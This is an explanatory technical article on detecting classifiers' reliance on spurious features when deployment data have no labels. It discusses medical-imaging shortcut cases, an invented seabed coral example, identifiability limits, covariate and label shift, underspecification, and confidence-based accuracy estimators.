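# Detecting a model's reliance on wrong features when nobody can label its deployment data

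## What it means to rely on a wrong feature, and why labels may be missing

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, for instance X-ray images into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers supply many examples with the correct answers, called labels, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. They hold back some labelled examples to measure accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. The training and test examples together make up the source data. The inputs that the classifier receives in use are the target data, which usually have no labels.

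A good score on the held-out test data is evidence of good performance on the target data only to the extent that the two datasets are similar. Any difference between their distributions is a distribution shift, which can come from a new hospital, another camera, or a change in how common a disease is. Many shifts do little harm, but a shift becomes dangerous when it breaks a regularity that the model's outputs depend on.

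### Intended and wrong features

A feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of an object or the colour behind it. The intended feature is the property the task is about, and it stays linked to the right answer. A wrong feature, also called a "spurious feature" or "shortcut", predicts the label in the source data but may not do so in the target data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of failures as shortcut learning. One example is a classifier that recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows elsewhere, because it had learned to predict "cow" from grass.

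They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images perfectly: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

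Which feature counts as wrong depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where water in the background is irrelevant to classifying the bird but is the relevant feature for classifying the habitat. The survey traces some correlations between irrelevant features and labels to the world itself (waterbirds do spend more time near water) and others to how people collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures.

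A correlation in the data makes a model faulty only if the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly. The review adds that a second program's ability to identify the hospital or scanner from a model's internal representation does not, by itself, show that the model relies on that information. A network can contain information that has little effect on its output.

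### Incomplete and complete correlation

Chest X-rays supply two well-documented cases, and they differ in a way that matters for everything that follows.

In the first example, the wrong feature was the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their network reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.861 on the pooled test set. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9%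 of the images from the two sites, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right.

The team resampled the training data to test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. With pneumonia equally common at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases. The held-out scores are more precise, and they rose as the shortcut became more useful.

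This correlation was incomplete, since most Mount Sinai patients had no pneumonia and some NIH patients did. A careful tester could use these exceptions to find the problem before deployment. The pooled network's AUROC was only 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, found the same pattern in breast cancer screening, with an AUROC of 0.945 on pooled American and British images but 0.838 and 0.892, respectively, on each country alone. Cancer was far more common in the British data. They then compared a subset of British cancers and American healthy cases, where predicting from country would give the right answer, with a subset that reversed the pairing. The AUROC gap between the subsets was 0.367, and balancing the training data by country cut it to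 0.092.

The second X-ray case has no such exceptions. Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this type. Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated positives from negatives perfectly. The detectors did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. Part of the cause was again the left/right marker, whose style differed between the sources. When the researchers pasted the marker from a positive image into a negative one, the model's odds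 of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses the term "complete correlation" for source data in which a spurious attribute predicts the label with perfect accuracy. A held-out test cannot expose reliance on that attribute if it comes from a random split of the labelled data, as it usually does, because the test images carry the same correlation as the training images. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, warn of the resulting overconfidence in surgical imaging, where the instruments nearly always sit in the zone that is safe to cut. A tester can find the exceptions to an incomplete correlation and score them separately, but a complete correlation has no exceptions. A rule based on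 the spurious attribute and a rule based on the intended feature then give the same output on every input the source can produce, so they get the same score on any test drawn from it, and collecting more source data does not help.

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's reliance on a wrong feature changes as that feature becomes more correlated with the label. They trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease on images from two scanners of the same product line, and chose the training patients so that the correlation between scanner and disease ranged from zero to complete. At zero, the classifiers did about equally well on both scanners. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, and at complete correlation the output depended on the scanner alone. The scanner was also easier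 to detect than the disease, with an AUROC of 1.0 against roughly 0.77. The team expects weaker effects where the device leaves a fainter trace or the diagnosis is simpler, so 0.25 is not a general threshold.

### An invented seabed survey

The later arguments can be checked against a simple invented example, in which a team trains a model to say whether a photograph of the seabed shows coral. In every training image with coral, the coral sits on rock, and every image without coral shows sand. Two models fit these data. A "rock detector" outputs "coral" whenever an image shows rock, and a "shape detector" outputs "coral" whenever an image contains the shape of a coral. Both score 100% on the source data, including the held-out part.

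The team then sends a camera to a new site and receives 1,000 images, 250 of each combination.

| Image at the new site | Number | Rock detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral on rock | 250 | coral (right) | coral (right) |
| Coral on sand | 250 | no coral (wrong) | coral (right) |
| Bare rock | 250 | coral (wrong) | no coral (right) |
| Bare sand | 250 | no coral (right) | no coral (right) |

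The rock detector is now right on 50% of the images and the shape detector on 100%. The team does not have the words in brackets, only the images and the outputs of whichever model it happened to train. A simple count of outputs will not help, because each detector reports coral in exactly 500 images. (In a clear photograph anyone could see the coral, of course. The example stands in for tasks where nobody can.)

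### Three reasons why labels may be missing

Labels are often missing only because they are expensive. Zech and colleagues had more than 42,000 Mount Sinai X-rays without labels, so they labelled 405 of the written reports by hand and trained a text-processing program to infer the rest. With a larger budget, they could have labelled more by hand. In the coral example, a random sample of 100 labelled images from the new site would be enough to reveal the problem, because the rock detector would get about half of them wrong.

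Sometimes labels arrive late. Tsue and colleagues counted a mammogram as a cancer case if a biopsy within the following 12 months found a malignancy, and required two years of follow-up for a "no cancer" label. A clinic that starts using such a model today cannot fully score its predictions until that follow-up is complete.

In the third situation, the only one we consider here, nobody can supply the labels at any price or after any wait. This can happen because the physical evidence is missing. Suppose a camera photographs a stretch of seabed that no person has visited, and the species in the pictures differ in ways that only a specimen would reveal, but the expedition brought back no specimens. Experts can give opinions about the images, but nobody can check them. Labels can also be missing because human judgement is limited. A model may assess whether an intricate piece of research holds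 up, at a level where the best specialists can no longer tell a sound assessment from a plausible but mistaken one.

A task can be hard without belonging to this group. A mathematical proof may be far beyond what any person could have found, but if it is written in a formal language, a program can determine whether it is correct by checking every step against fixed rules.

### Whether accuracy has fallen, and which feature the model uses

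Without labels, a user of the model faces two questions: whether accuracy has fallen on the target data, and which feature the outputs depend on. Answering one may not answer the other. The coral example makes them easy to confuse, since the rock detector fails at the new site because it relies on rock.

A model can stay accurate while relying on the wrong feature. The rock detector would score 100% at another site where coral again grows only on rock and everything else is sand. DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their X-rays. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so part of the performance the model retained in the move to Spain may also have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a clinically worse possibility. X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, because the tube is the treatment.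 A model that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

Accuracy can also fall when a model doesn't rely on a wrong feature. If the water at the new site is murky, the shape detector will miss corals that it would have found in clear water. So DeGrave and colleagues did not treat the drop in Spain alone as proof of reliance on a wrong feature. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some "positive" X-rays might have shown no visible disease, which would have lowered the score of even a detector that relied on the right features. They relabelled the images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the gap remained.

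*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) defines standard error as the average loss over test points, and robust error as the average of the highest loss at each point across all possible values of the spurious feature. On the source data, the rock detector has a standard error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, because changing the background would make every correct output wrong. The shape detector has 0% on both. Robust error therefore shows a difference between the two models that the held-out test misses, but measuring it requires first identifying the suspect feature and being able to vary it.

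Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formula that connects reliance to deployment error. Write *c* for the intended feature, *w* for the wrong feature, *y* for the correct label as a number (1 for coral, 0 for none) and *h*(*c*, *w*) for the model's output. Let *h̄*(*c*) be the average output over all target inputs that share the same *c*, so that the influence of *w* averages out. With all averages taken over the target data,

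$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar h-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\bar h)^2\big].$$

The left side is the squared deployment error. The first term on the right is the squared error of *h̄*, the predictor averaged over the wrong feature, and the second is the variation in output that the wrong feature causes. The formula follows from writing *h* − *y* as (*h* − *h̄*) + (*h̄* − *y*), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term, twice the average of (*h* − *h̄*)(*h̄* − *y*), is zero provided that *w* carries no further information about *y* in the target data once *c* is fixed. The two factors then vary independently for each value of *c*, and the first averages to zero.

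The new coral site meets the condition because shape determines the label regardless of background. The rock detector outputs 1 on rock and 0 on sand. For either shape, half the images show rock, so *h̄* is always 0.5. The label and the detector's output both differ from *h̄* by 0.5 on every image, so the first and second terms are each 0.5² = 0.25. They sum to 0.5, the share of images the rock detector gets wrong. For the shape detector, both terms are zero.

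The second term does not contain *y*, so anyone who can separate the wrong feature from the intended one could in principle estimate it from unlabelled images. Estimating the first term still requires labels or an assumption in their place.

In their own experiment, Tanaka and colleagues used a case where they could change the wrong feature without changing the right answer. Their models predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of those values leaves the correct prediction unchanged. But after stretching, the share of variance that the full model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model limited to features that stretching cannot alter stayed at 0.45, so the model that scored lower on the ordinary test was more dependable.

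The condition can easily fail outside such constructed cases. In murky water, a coral's shape may be only half visible, and if coral at that site still tends to grow on rock, the background adds real information. The cross term then need not vanish, and averaging out the background could increase the error. The formula also doesn't show that a model retrained without the wrong feature will do better, because it compares a model with its own average, while retraining produces a different model with its own first term. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* studies this risk in a setting where the intended features fully determine the label but there are too few training examples to establish how.

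## What unlabelled data can and cannot settle

The first step of an audit is to write down the assumptions about the shift. Every label-free accuracy estimate depends on such assumptions, and the target inputs can rarely confirm them.

### Two worlds behind the same images

At the new coral site, the right answer followed the shape in the picture. Suppose instead that the survey is meant to find living coral. The coral shapes on sand are dead skeletons that a storm broke off, and the rock that looks bare has a living crust too thin for the camera to resolve. The right answer is then "coral" wherever there is rock. The 1,000 images are the same in both cases, and so are the source data, where coral shapes and rock always occurred together. But the rock detector is 50% accurate in the first case and 100% accurate in the second, while the shape detector is 100% accurate in the first and 50%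 accurate in the second.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the difficulty is general. They assumed perfect knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, as if both datasets were infinite. Even then, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable (only one value is possible) if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), the probability of label *y* given input *x* in the target data.

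In one direction, the proof is that anyone who knows how likely each label is for each input can calculate any classifier's error. For the other direction, suppose two versions of *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) both fit. Consider a classifier that outputs "no coral" wherever the first version makes coral more likely than the second does, and "coral" wherever it makes coral less likely. This classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first version on every input where the two differ, so its error differs between two worlds that produce identical data. For the two coral worlds, it gives the same outputs as the rock detector on the 500 disputed images.

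The result applies to classifiers in general, with a few exceptions. For example, a program that outputs "coral" for every image is right on 500 of the 1,000 images in either world.

So no estimator works for every kind of shift. An estimate that depends only on source data and target inputs must be the same in both coral worlds. An estimate of 75% is off by 25 points in each, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. Garg and colleagues say this limit also applies to their own method, which estimates accuracy from the model's confidence.

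More images from the site would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that may return several labels when unsure. A label-free rule that must be reliable for every class in two such worlds has to return needlessly large sets of labels in one of them. At the coral site, such a rule would have to answer "coral or no coral" on most of the disputed images.

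### Covariate shift and label shift

Two common assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Under label shift, the shares of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe an X-ray model that was trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia and then, one January, flags 5% of patients. If an outbreak has made pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray, this is label shift.

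Either assumption permits importance weighting, which counts each source error more or less heavily depending on how common such cases are in the target data. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output, and let **1**[*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*] equal 1 when it is wrong and 0 otherwise. With averages over the source data, the estimated target error is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right] \text{ (covariate shift)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right] \text{ (label shift)}.$$

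The first formula needs only inputs, while the second also needs the target class shares, which Lipton and colleagues infer from the classifier's outputs. Under label shift, the classifier flags the same fraction of each class as it did on the source data, so the target class shares can be calculated from the overall fraction it flags. This requires that every target class occurs in the source data and that the classifier's outputs differ statistically between classes.

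Take an invented clinic where the only feature is whether a patient coughs, and the classifier flags everyone who does.

| 1,000 source patients | Cough (flagged) | No cough |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 |

The classifier is wrong on 100 patients, an error rate of 10%. In the target data, 50% of patients cough, up from 18%.

Under covariate shift, each coughing patient gets a weight of 50/18 ≈ 2.78 and every other patient gets 50/82 ≈ 0.61. The 90 false alarms then count as 250 errors and the 10 missed cases as about 6, so the estimated error is 25.6%.

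Under label shift, 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of the others still cough. If half of all patients cough, half must have pneumonia, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Pneumonia patients therefore get a weight of 50/10 = 5, and the others get 50/90 ≈ 0.56. With these weights, the missed cases and the false alarms each count as 50 errors, so the estimated error is 10%.

The target inputs don't favour either figure, but knowing why more patients cough might help to choose between them. An outbreak would support label shift, and a new policy of referring anyone with a cough would support covariate shift. Garg and colleagues work through a similar case with overlapping bell curves and find that the two formulas disagree for every classifier.

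*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that label shift holds separately within each group of people, which might suit hospitals whose disease rates change by different amounts. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes another, sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few features may change together while the remaining features keep their distribution given those. But weaker assumptions allow more possible shifts, and *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) notes that different joint shifts can yield exactly the same inputs. Software can add a penalty that picks one of these shifts, but getting a single answer this way doesn't mean the data determined it.

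### Combinations that the source data lack

The covariate shift formula also needs shared support, meaning that every kind of input in the target data must also occur in the source data. If two features always occur together in the source data, a target input with only one of them breaks this condition. For example, the source data contain no coral on sand, so *p*ₛ(*x*) is zero for such inputs and the weight has no finite value. *Engression* (2023) notes that weights tend to infinity as source examples become rarer in a region where target data still occur.

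A program that only reweights source examples may give no such warning, because those examples don't include the missing combination. Suppose half the source images show coral on rock and half show bare sand. Each kind makes up a quarter of the target images, so each gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The rock detector makes no errors on the source images, so its estimated error is zero however many errors it makes on the other 500 target images. One sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.5, the share of the target data that the source covers, when they should average 1. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 hides this sign. Assuming covariate shift only narrows the rock detector's target accuracy to between 50% and 100%, and the two worlds are the ends of that range.

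The clue is harder to interpret with real photographs. No two are identical, so whether the source data "covers" a new image depends on which features one compares.

Assuming label shift does no better in this example, but the images can at least show that the assumption is false. If each class had kept its appearance, images with coral would still always show it on rock, and images without coral would still always show bare sand, so the 500 disputed images could not exist. A team that applied the formula anyway would estimate that the rock detector is 100% accurate.

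A missing combination can sometimes be recovered with one more assumption. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) uses an "anchor set", a region of inputs where the group missing from the source data never occurs but the familiar one does. Suppose rippled sand makes up 40% of bare-sand images in the source data and 20% of all sand images at the new site. If coral never grows on rippled sand, and bare sand looks the same at both sites, then half the new sand images show bare sand and the rest show coral. The calculation needs no target labels, but someone has to know that coral never grows on rippled sand.

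### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation aims to train a model that does well on target data, using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Its limits resemble those of accuracy estimation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues considered three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some single classifier among the candidates does well on both datasets, and covariate shift holds. They proved that success cannot be guaranteed without both of the first two, even under covariate shift, the most popular of the three. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a learner can still, with high probability, have an error above one half when covariate shift holds and the inputs are similar. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable data where reweighting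 greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other.

Assumptions that make the task possible in principle may not make it practical. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, showed that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs.

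A standard inequality, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, restates and then sharpens, separates what is measurable from what is not. For a classifier *h* and a set of candidate classifiers,

$$\mathrm{err}_t(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_s(h) + \mathrm{disc} + \lambda.$$

The first term on the right is the source error. The second is the largest increase, from source to target, in how often *h* disagrees with any one candidate. This term can be estimated without target labels, and the search for a rival model, described later, builds on it. The third term, *λ*, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single candidate achieves. It cannot in general be estimated without target labels.

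Let *h* be the rock detector and let the candidates be the two coral detectors. The source error is 0, and disagreement with the shape detector rises from 0% to 50%, so disc is 0.5. If the label follows either rock or shape, one candidate is perfect and *λ* is 0. The rock detector's error is then at most 50%, and it is exactly 50% if the label follows shape. If the label follows some third property, *λ* is above zero by an amount nobody can measure without labels. Stavropoulos obtains a tighter guarantee by changing how the model is trained, but the guarantee still includes *λ*.

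### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gathered evidence that training often fails to pick the right rule, which makes these theorems matter more. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. A model with the right rule would score as well as the others, and arbitrary details of training determine which model the procedure returns. In the pneumonia case in the previous section, by contrast, using the hospital as a shortcut raised the held-out score.

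The team retrained models while changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Pairs of these models disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary test images and 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Another experiment measured how strongly language models associated professions with gender when judging whether two sentences were similar. Across retrained models, the correlation between these associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' test scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

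*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same pattern in speech recognition after adapting one pretrained model with six random seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the source collection, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that scored best on the source collection did worst on the other one. An audit result therefore applies to one trained model and may not hold after retraining with the same data and code.

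Retraining a model with different seeds can reveal that more than one feature fits the source data, but only if the retrained copies rely on different features. If rock is much easier to learn than shape, every seed may produce a rock detector. D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative for this reason.

### What can stand in for labels

The data fit several worlds, so excluding any of them requires other information. The most direct source is knowledge of what the task means. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which depends on both how fast the infection spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many combinations of the two fit the counts perfectly but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists narrow down the combinations with outside evidence, such as studies of how long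 patients carry the virus. At the coral site, a biologist could exclude the second world by ruling out dead skeletons and invisible crusts. The team could then label the images by shape and calculate the rock detector's 50%.

A tester can use a known symmetry to detect errors without knowing the right answer. The tester only needs to know that a certain change to the input doesn't change the right answer. If the model's output changes anyway, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. An unchanged output doesn't show that the model is right, because a model that always gives the same output passes every such test.

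If several models or people make mistakes independently, how often they agree can also help estimate how often each is right. Repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) studied models that wrote programs from incomplete task descriptions. On 50.3% to 73.0% of such tasks from one benchmark, ten attempts by the same model all behaved identically, so comparing them would not have revealed that the description allowed other readings.

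Finally, one can limit which functions count as plausible. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, predict the effects of drug combinations from data on single drugs. They prove that the single-drug data determine the combined effects if the response has a particular form, which includes a random term that acts inside the interaction and pushes the result in one direction only. The single-drug data do not guarantee that the response to a real pair of drugs has this form, and the neural networks in their software do not enforce every condition.

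The checks in the following sections each rely on one or more of these substitutes.

| Family of checks | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting source errors | Covariate shift with shared support, or label shift with every class in the source data | Coral appears on sand for the first time |
| The model's own confidence | Confidence is related to correctness in the same way on source and target data | The rock detector is just as confident about bare rock |
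| Agreement between models | Mistakes differ enough between models to show up as disagreement | Every model detects rock |
| Search for a rival model | The true labelling departs from the model's outputs no more than the strongest rival found | The search finds only weak rivals |
| Models trained on different features | One of the models uses the intended feature, and the features come apart in the target data | No model learns shape |
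| Consistency checks | Correct answers obey a known relation that mistakes tend to break | The wrong rule obeys it too |
| Tests of a suspected feature | The tester can name the feature and change it without changing the right answer | Editing the background also hides part of the coral |
| Unsupervised elicitation (drawing out a model's best answers without labels) | The model has the relevant knowledge, and the method favours it over other coherent patterns | Another pattern is just as coherent and easier to find |

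## Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class. For one seabed image, the output might be 0.93 for "coral" and 0.07 for "no coral". The highest probability is the model's confidence. If wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence than right ones, a drop in confidence on the target data suggests that accuracy has dropped too. This check needs only the trained model, some held-out labelled source data and the target inputs.

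### Three ways to turn confidence into an accuracy estimate

The simplest estimator, average confidence, estimates the model's accuracy as its mean confidence on the target data. This works if the model is calibrated on that data, meaning that about 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise for other values.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so testers usually recalibrate them on held-out source data first. The standard technique, temperature scaling, divides every logit (the raw score a network computes for each class before it computes probabilities) by the same number *T*. The tester chooses *T* so that the probabilities fit the source labels as well as possible. With logits of 4 for "coral" and 0 for "no coral", the confidence is 98%, and *T* = 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the answer. But a model calibrated on source data may not be calibrated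 on target data.

Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates target accuracy by subtracting the drop in the model's average confidence between the source and target data from the known source accuracy. Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), in which the tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target inputs above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy.

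Write *A*ₛ for source accuracy, *c*(*x*) for the confidence on input *x*, and *c̄*ₛ and *c̄*ₜ for its averages on source and target data. The three estimates are

$$\hat A_{\text{AC}}=\bar c_t,\qquad \hat A_{\text{DoC}}=A_s-(\bar c_s-\bar c_t),\qquad \hat A_{\text{ATC}}=P_t\big[c(x)>\tau\big]\ \text{ with }\tau\text{ such that }P_s\big[c(x)>\tau\big]=A_s.$$

Suppose a model has a source accuracy of 90%, and its average confidence is 95% on source data and 85% on target data. Average confidence gives an estimated target accuracy of 85%. DoC subtracts the 10-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy, which gives 80%. If 90% of source images have a confidence above 0.70, the ATC threshold is 0.70. If 74% of target images exceed that threshold, ATC gives an estimate of 74%.

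ATC can estimate accuracy without separating right outputs from wrong ones. Some wrong outputs lie above the threshold and some right ones lie below it, but on the source data these two groups are the same size, so they cancel out in the estimate. The estimate is accurate on the target data if the two groups are also the same size there.

All three estimators therefore need the relation between confidence and correctness to carry over to the target data. Given the impossibility result in the previous section, this requires an assumption about the shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is covariate shift, in which the probability of a label given the input stays the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that if this probability changes, a model may remain confident in answers that have become wrong.

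### The 2022 comparison

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on a wide range of image and text datasets. They trained each model on source data, applied it to shifted datasets, and used the labels of those datasets only to score the estimates. They measured the average estimation error, which is the absolute difference in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. The table gives some of their results after temperature scaling, with two-model disagreement, covered in the next section, as a baseline. The ATC figures use negative entropy instead of the highest probability. Negative entropy depends on all the class probabilities and is higher when they are concentrated on few classes.

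| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

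ATC did best in every row, and on the new ImageNet photographs it was off by less than one point. The errors were much larger for Living-17 and Nonliving-26 when the target data contained new subpopulations, meaning that the classes stayed the same but a class such as "bear" included kinds of bear absent from training. With an average error of 18 points, an estimate of 80% could mean a true accuracy of 62%, and some individual errors must have been larger.

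In most rows, average confidence and DoC give nearly the same result. This is expected because successful temperature scaling brings average source confidence close to source accuracy, and the two formulas coincide when those values are equal. Scaling did not help in every case, and on artificially corrupted ImageNet images it raised ATC's error from 2.61 to 4.89 points.

A later comparison shows that ATC's lead depends on the models and shifts tested. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, included models from different stages of training. Across 18 groups of shifts, the average error was 8.48 points for ATC and 12.30 for average confidence. On handwritten digits, however, the error was 13.80 points for ATC and 1.97 for average confidence. Garg and colleagues had found the reverse on digits, with errors of 3.50 points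 for ATC and 14.81 for average confidence.

### A classifier with two features

These averages don't show what happens when a model relies on a wrong feature. Garg and colleagues analysed that case in a toy model simple enough to work through by hand.

Each input has two features. The intended feature is a number whose sign always matches the right label. The wrong feature is either +1 or −1 and usually has the same sign as the intended one. We call an input misleading if the two signs differ. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the sum to predict the label. Its confidence rises with the sum's distance from zero, so this distance can serve as the confidence score.

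Let both weights be 1, and let the size of the intended feature be uniform between 0.2 and 4.2. On an ordinary point, the two features add up, so the score is at least 1.2 and the classifier is right. On a misleading point, the wrong feature shifts the sum by 1 towards the wrong answer, so the classifier errs whenever the intended feature is smaller than 1. This happens on 0.8/4 = 20% of misleading points.

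If 10% of source points are misleading, the source error is 2%. ATC needs a threshold with 2% of source points below it, which means 20% of the misleading ones. The threshold is 0.4, because a misleading point scores below 0.4 when its intended feature is between 0.6 and 1.4, which is again 0.8/4, or 20%, of the range. Half of the points below the threshold are correct outputs (intended feature from 1 to 1.4). In the error estimate, they offset an equal number of confident mistakes above the threshold (intended feature from 0.2 to 0.6).

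If the share of misleading points rises to 90%, the true error rises to 0.9 × 20% = 18%. The share of points below the threshold also rises to 18%, so ATC estimates the error exactly. It succeeds because the shift makes misleading points more common without changing what they look like. Garg and colleagues proved that, given enough source data, ATC's estimate remains accurate under this kind of shift for any positive weight on the intended feature.

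The result no longer holds if the intended feature also becomes weaker, as the outline of a coral might in murky water. Suppose the intended feature's size in the target data is uniform between 0.2 and 1.2. The classifier now errs on 80% of misleading points, so the true error is 72%. But only the 60% of misleading points with an intended feature above 0.6 score below the threshold, so ATC estimates the error at 54%.

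When the intended feature's size is between 0.2 and 0.6, the classifier gets every misleading point wrong, and the true error is 90%. Its score on each of these points is 1 minus the size of the intended feature, so it is more confident in its mistakes when the evidence for the right answer is weaker. None of these scores is below 0.4, so ATC estimates an error of zero.

Finally, if the weight on the intended feature is zero, the score is 1 and the confidence is 73% on every input. The true error equals the share of misleading points, so it rises from 10% to 90% while the confidence stays the same. No threshold has exactly 10% of source points below it, and the closest choice has none, so ATC estimates an error of zero both before and after the shift.

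The next table adds the other two estimators, without temperature scaling. In every row, 10% of source points and 90% of target points are misleading.

| Classifier and target data | True error | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, sizes 0.2 to 4.2 | 18% | 23% | 16% | 18% |
| Equal weights, sizes 0.2 to 1.2 | 72% | 39% | 33% | 54% |
| Equal weights, sizes 0.2 to 0.6 | 90% | 34% | 28% | 0% |
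| No weight on the intended feature | 90% | 27% | 10% | 0% |

When a classifier uses both features, its confidence falls if they conflict, and the estimators detect this. A classifier that uses only the wrong feature never faces such a conflict, so complete reliance on a wrong feature can be the hardest to detect. In the coral example, if the rock detector's confidence depends only on the rock, all three estimators give the new site the same accuracy as the source data, 100% after calibration, when the true figure is 50%.

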